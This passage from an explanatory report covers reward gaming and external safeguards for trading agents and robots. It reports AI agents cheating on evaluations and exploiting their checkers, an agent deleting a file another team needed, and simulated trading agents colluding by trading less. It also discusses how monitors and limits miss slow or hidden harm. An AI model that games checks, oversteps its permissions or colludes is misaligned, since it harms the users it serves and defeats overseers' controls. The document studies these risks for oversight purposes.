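If the price is $50 when the order arrives and the agent's buying raises the average price to $50.50 for everyone, the cost measured against VWAP is zero, although the client has paid 1% more than the arrival price. An agent that did all the trading would match VWAP whatever it paid. There is no public evidence that Aiden has this problem, and RBC may well have other terms or limits that prevent it.

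Research on trading agents offers few measurements from live use. Xia and colleagues examined 80 studies of trading agents, mostly ones built on language models. The studies include backtests and simulations as well as live trading. Only 47 describe how the agent's orders turn into trades, and only 48 report controls for survivorship bias, the error of testing on a list of companies that leaves out those that failed.

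Regulators' surveys are too general to show an individual agent's reward or whether it failed. For example, in November 2024 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority reported that 75% of the UK financial firms they surveyed used AI, and that 2% of AI uses involved fully autonomous decisions.

The best-known trading accidents are not evidence about rewards either. In August 2012 the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes because of a failure in software that was not learning from a reward. Staff had installed new order-routing software on only seven of eight servers. On the eighth, a reused setting activated old code that kept sending orders because it no longer tracked how many had been filled.

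### Cheating by general AI agents

Researchers measure misbehaviour more openly in general AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, measures how often 20 models cheat in 25 scenarios. The lowest rate was 0.8% of runs, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports the highest as 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one case, an agent asked to free up shared storage deleted a file that another team was still using. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of its capability evaluations. Rates from the institute's cyber tests include 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 9.1% for Claude 4.7 Opus, according to The Next Web's *Every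 frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. These test rates do not show how often agents cheat in everyday work. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions, but does not show how common such cases are. The tests are relevant to robots and traders mainly as evidence that agents find unintended shortcuts, and that some models do so much more often than others on the same tasks. The percentages do not apply to robots and traders, because a walking policy cannot delete files or rewrite its own test.

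Robotics has no comparable shared benchmark, according to *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of methods for judging robot behaviour. It proposes scoring each robot's attempts twice, once with the checker used in training and once with several checkers new to the policy. A policy that has really improved should do well on both. If only the training score rises, the policy is probably exploiting its checker. The survey also warns that a failure detector calibrated on a fixed policy becomes less reliable when a policy trains against it.

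### Limits that apply whatever the reward

The public and regulators usually cannot inspect an agent's reward, so much of the protection comes from limits outside the reward. The US Market Access Rule, in force since 2011, requires brokers to block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits. They must also reject orders that appear to be mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate earlier ones.

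EU rules for algorithmic trading, in force since 2018, require limits on the price, value and volume of each order. They also require a strategy to switch off after a set number of repeated trades until a person switches it back on. Firms must monitor trading in real time and have a shutdown function that can immediately cancel all their unexecuted orders.

Such limits work only if software enforces them. The account that collected Knight Capital's unwanted positions had a limit of $2 million, but the firm had not linked it to any automatic control on its total exposure. Knight built up positions worth billions of dollars, and regulators later fined it $12 million for inadequate safeguards under the US rule.

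Robots have equivalent physical safeguards. The survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) mentions ISO 10218, an international safety standard for industrial robots. When a person came near, the robot on the motor line slowed to a speed meant to limit the force of a collision, and it stopped if the person came closer. When its force sensor detected a stuck cable, the robot pulled back a few millimetres and tried again.

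The ANYmal robot has temperature limits that protect its motors. Under ANYbotics' *Release 26.01*, it waits before climbing stairs if its drives reach 100 °C, and at 110 °C it pauses at the next waypoint. At 115 °C it prompts an operator to confirm before it lies down, and at 120 °C the drives switch off.

In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a laboratory project that trains a robot arm by reinforcement learning, a learned program handles many of the interventions, but a person can also override the robot with a handheld controller. The researchers report both the success rate and the share of steps under human control. Both figures are necessary because a robot that needs constant human help may appear reliable from its success rate alone.

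Each safeguard covers only some kinds of failure:

| Safeguard | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on each order | Wrong prices, huge orders, duplicates | A bad strategy made up of normal orders |
| Position and loss limits | Growing exposure and repeated losses | A sudden crash, or small costs that never reach the limit |
| Trading shutdown | Runaway orders that someone or something has detected | Losses on positions the firm already holds |
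| Force and speed limits | Dangerous contact and jammed parts | Gentle but faulty work, such as a loose cable |
| Human override | Mistakes that a person sees in time | Hidden or very fast mistakes |

Stopping an agent can itself cause harm. Cancelling a hedging agent's orders leaves the bank with whatever risk it had not yet hedged. ANYmal's protective stop cuts power to its motors, so the robot collapses. ANYbotics warns that this could injure people nearby. The safest response therefore depends on what the agent is doing when a problem appears.

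Slow harm is especially difficult to catch. If an execution agent trades $50 million a day for clients and costs them 0.02% more than necessary, they lose $10,000 a day, or $2.5 million over 250 trading days, without a single unusual order. If ordinary price movements make the average cost vary by 0.2% from day to day, it takes about 400 trading days for the extra cost to be two standard errors above zero. The extra cost would probably never trigger a daily loss limit.

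Limits on order size would not stop agents from colluding by trading less, as Dou and colleagues' simulated speculators did. EU firms must also monitor trading for market manipulation. This might catch an agent that places misleading orders, but an agent that holds back from trading looks much like one that is being cautious.

Kim, Park and colleagues describe a similar problem for robots, which can appear competent at every step of a long task while hidden risks build up. For example, the box-packing robot can make a weak crease without exceeding any force limit, and an operator watching may see nothing to correct.
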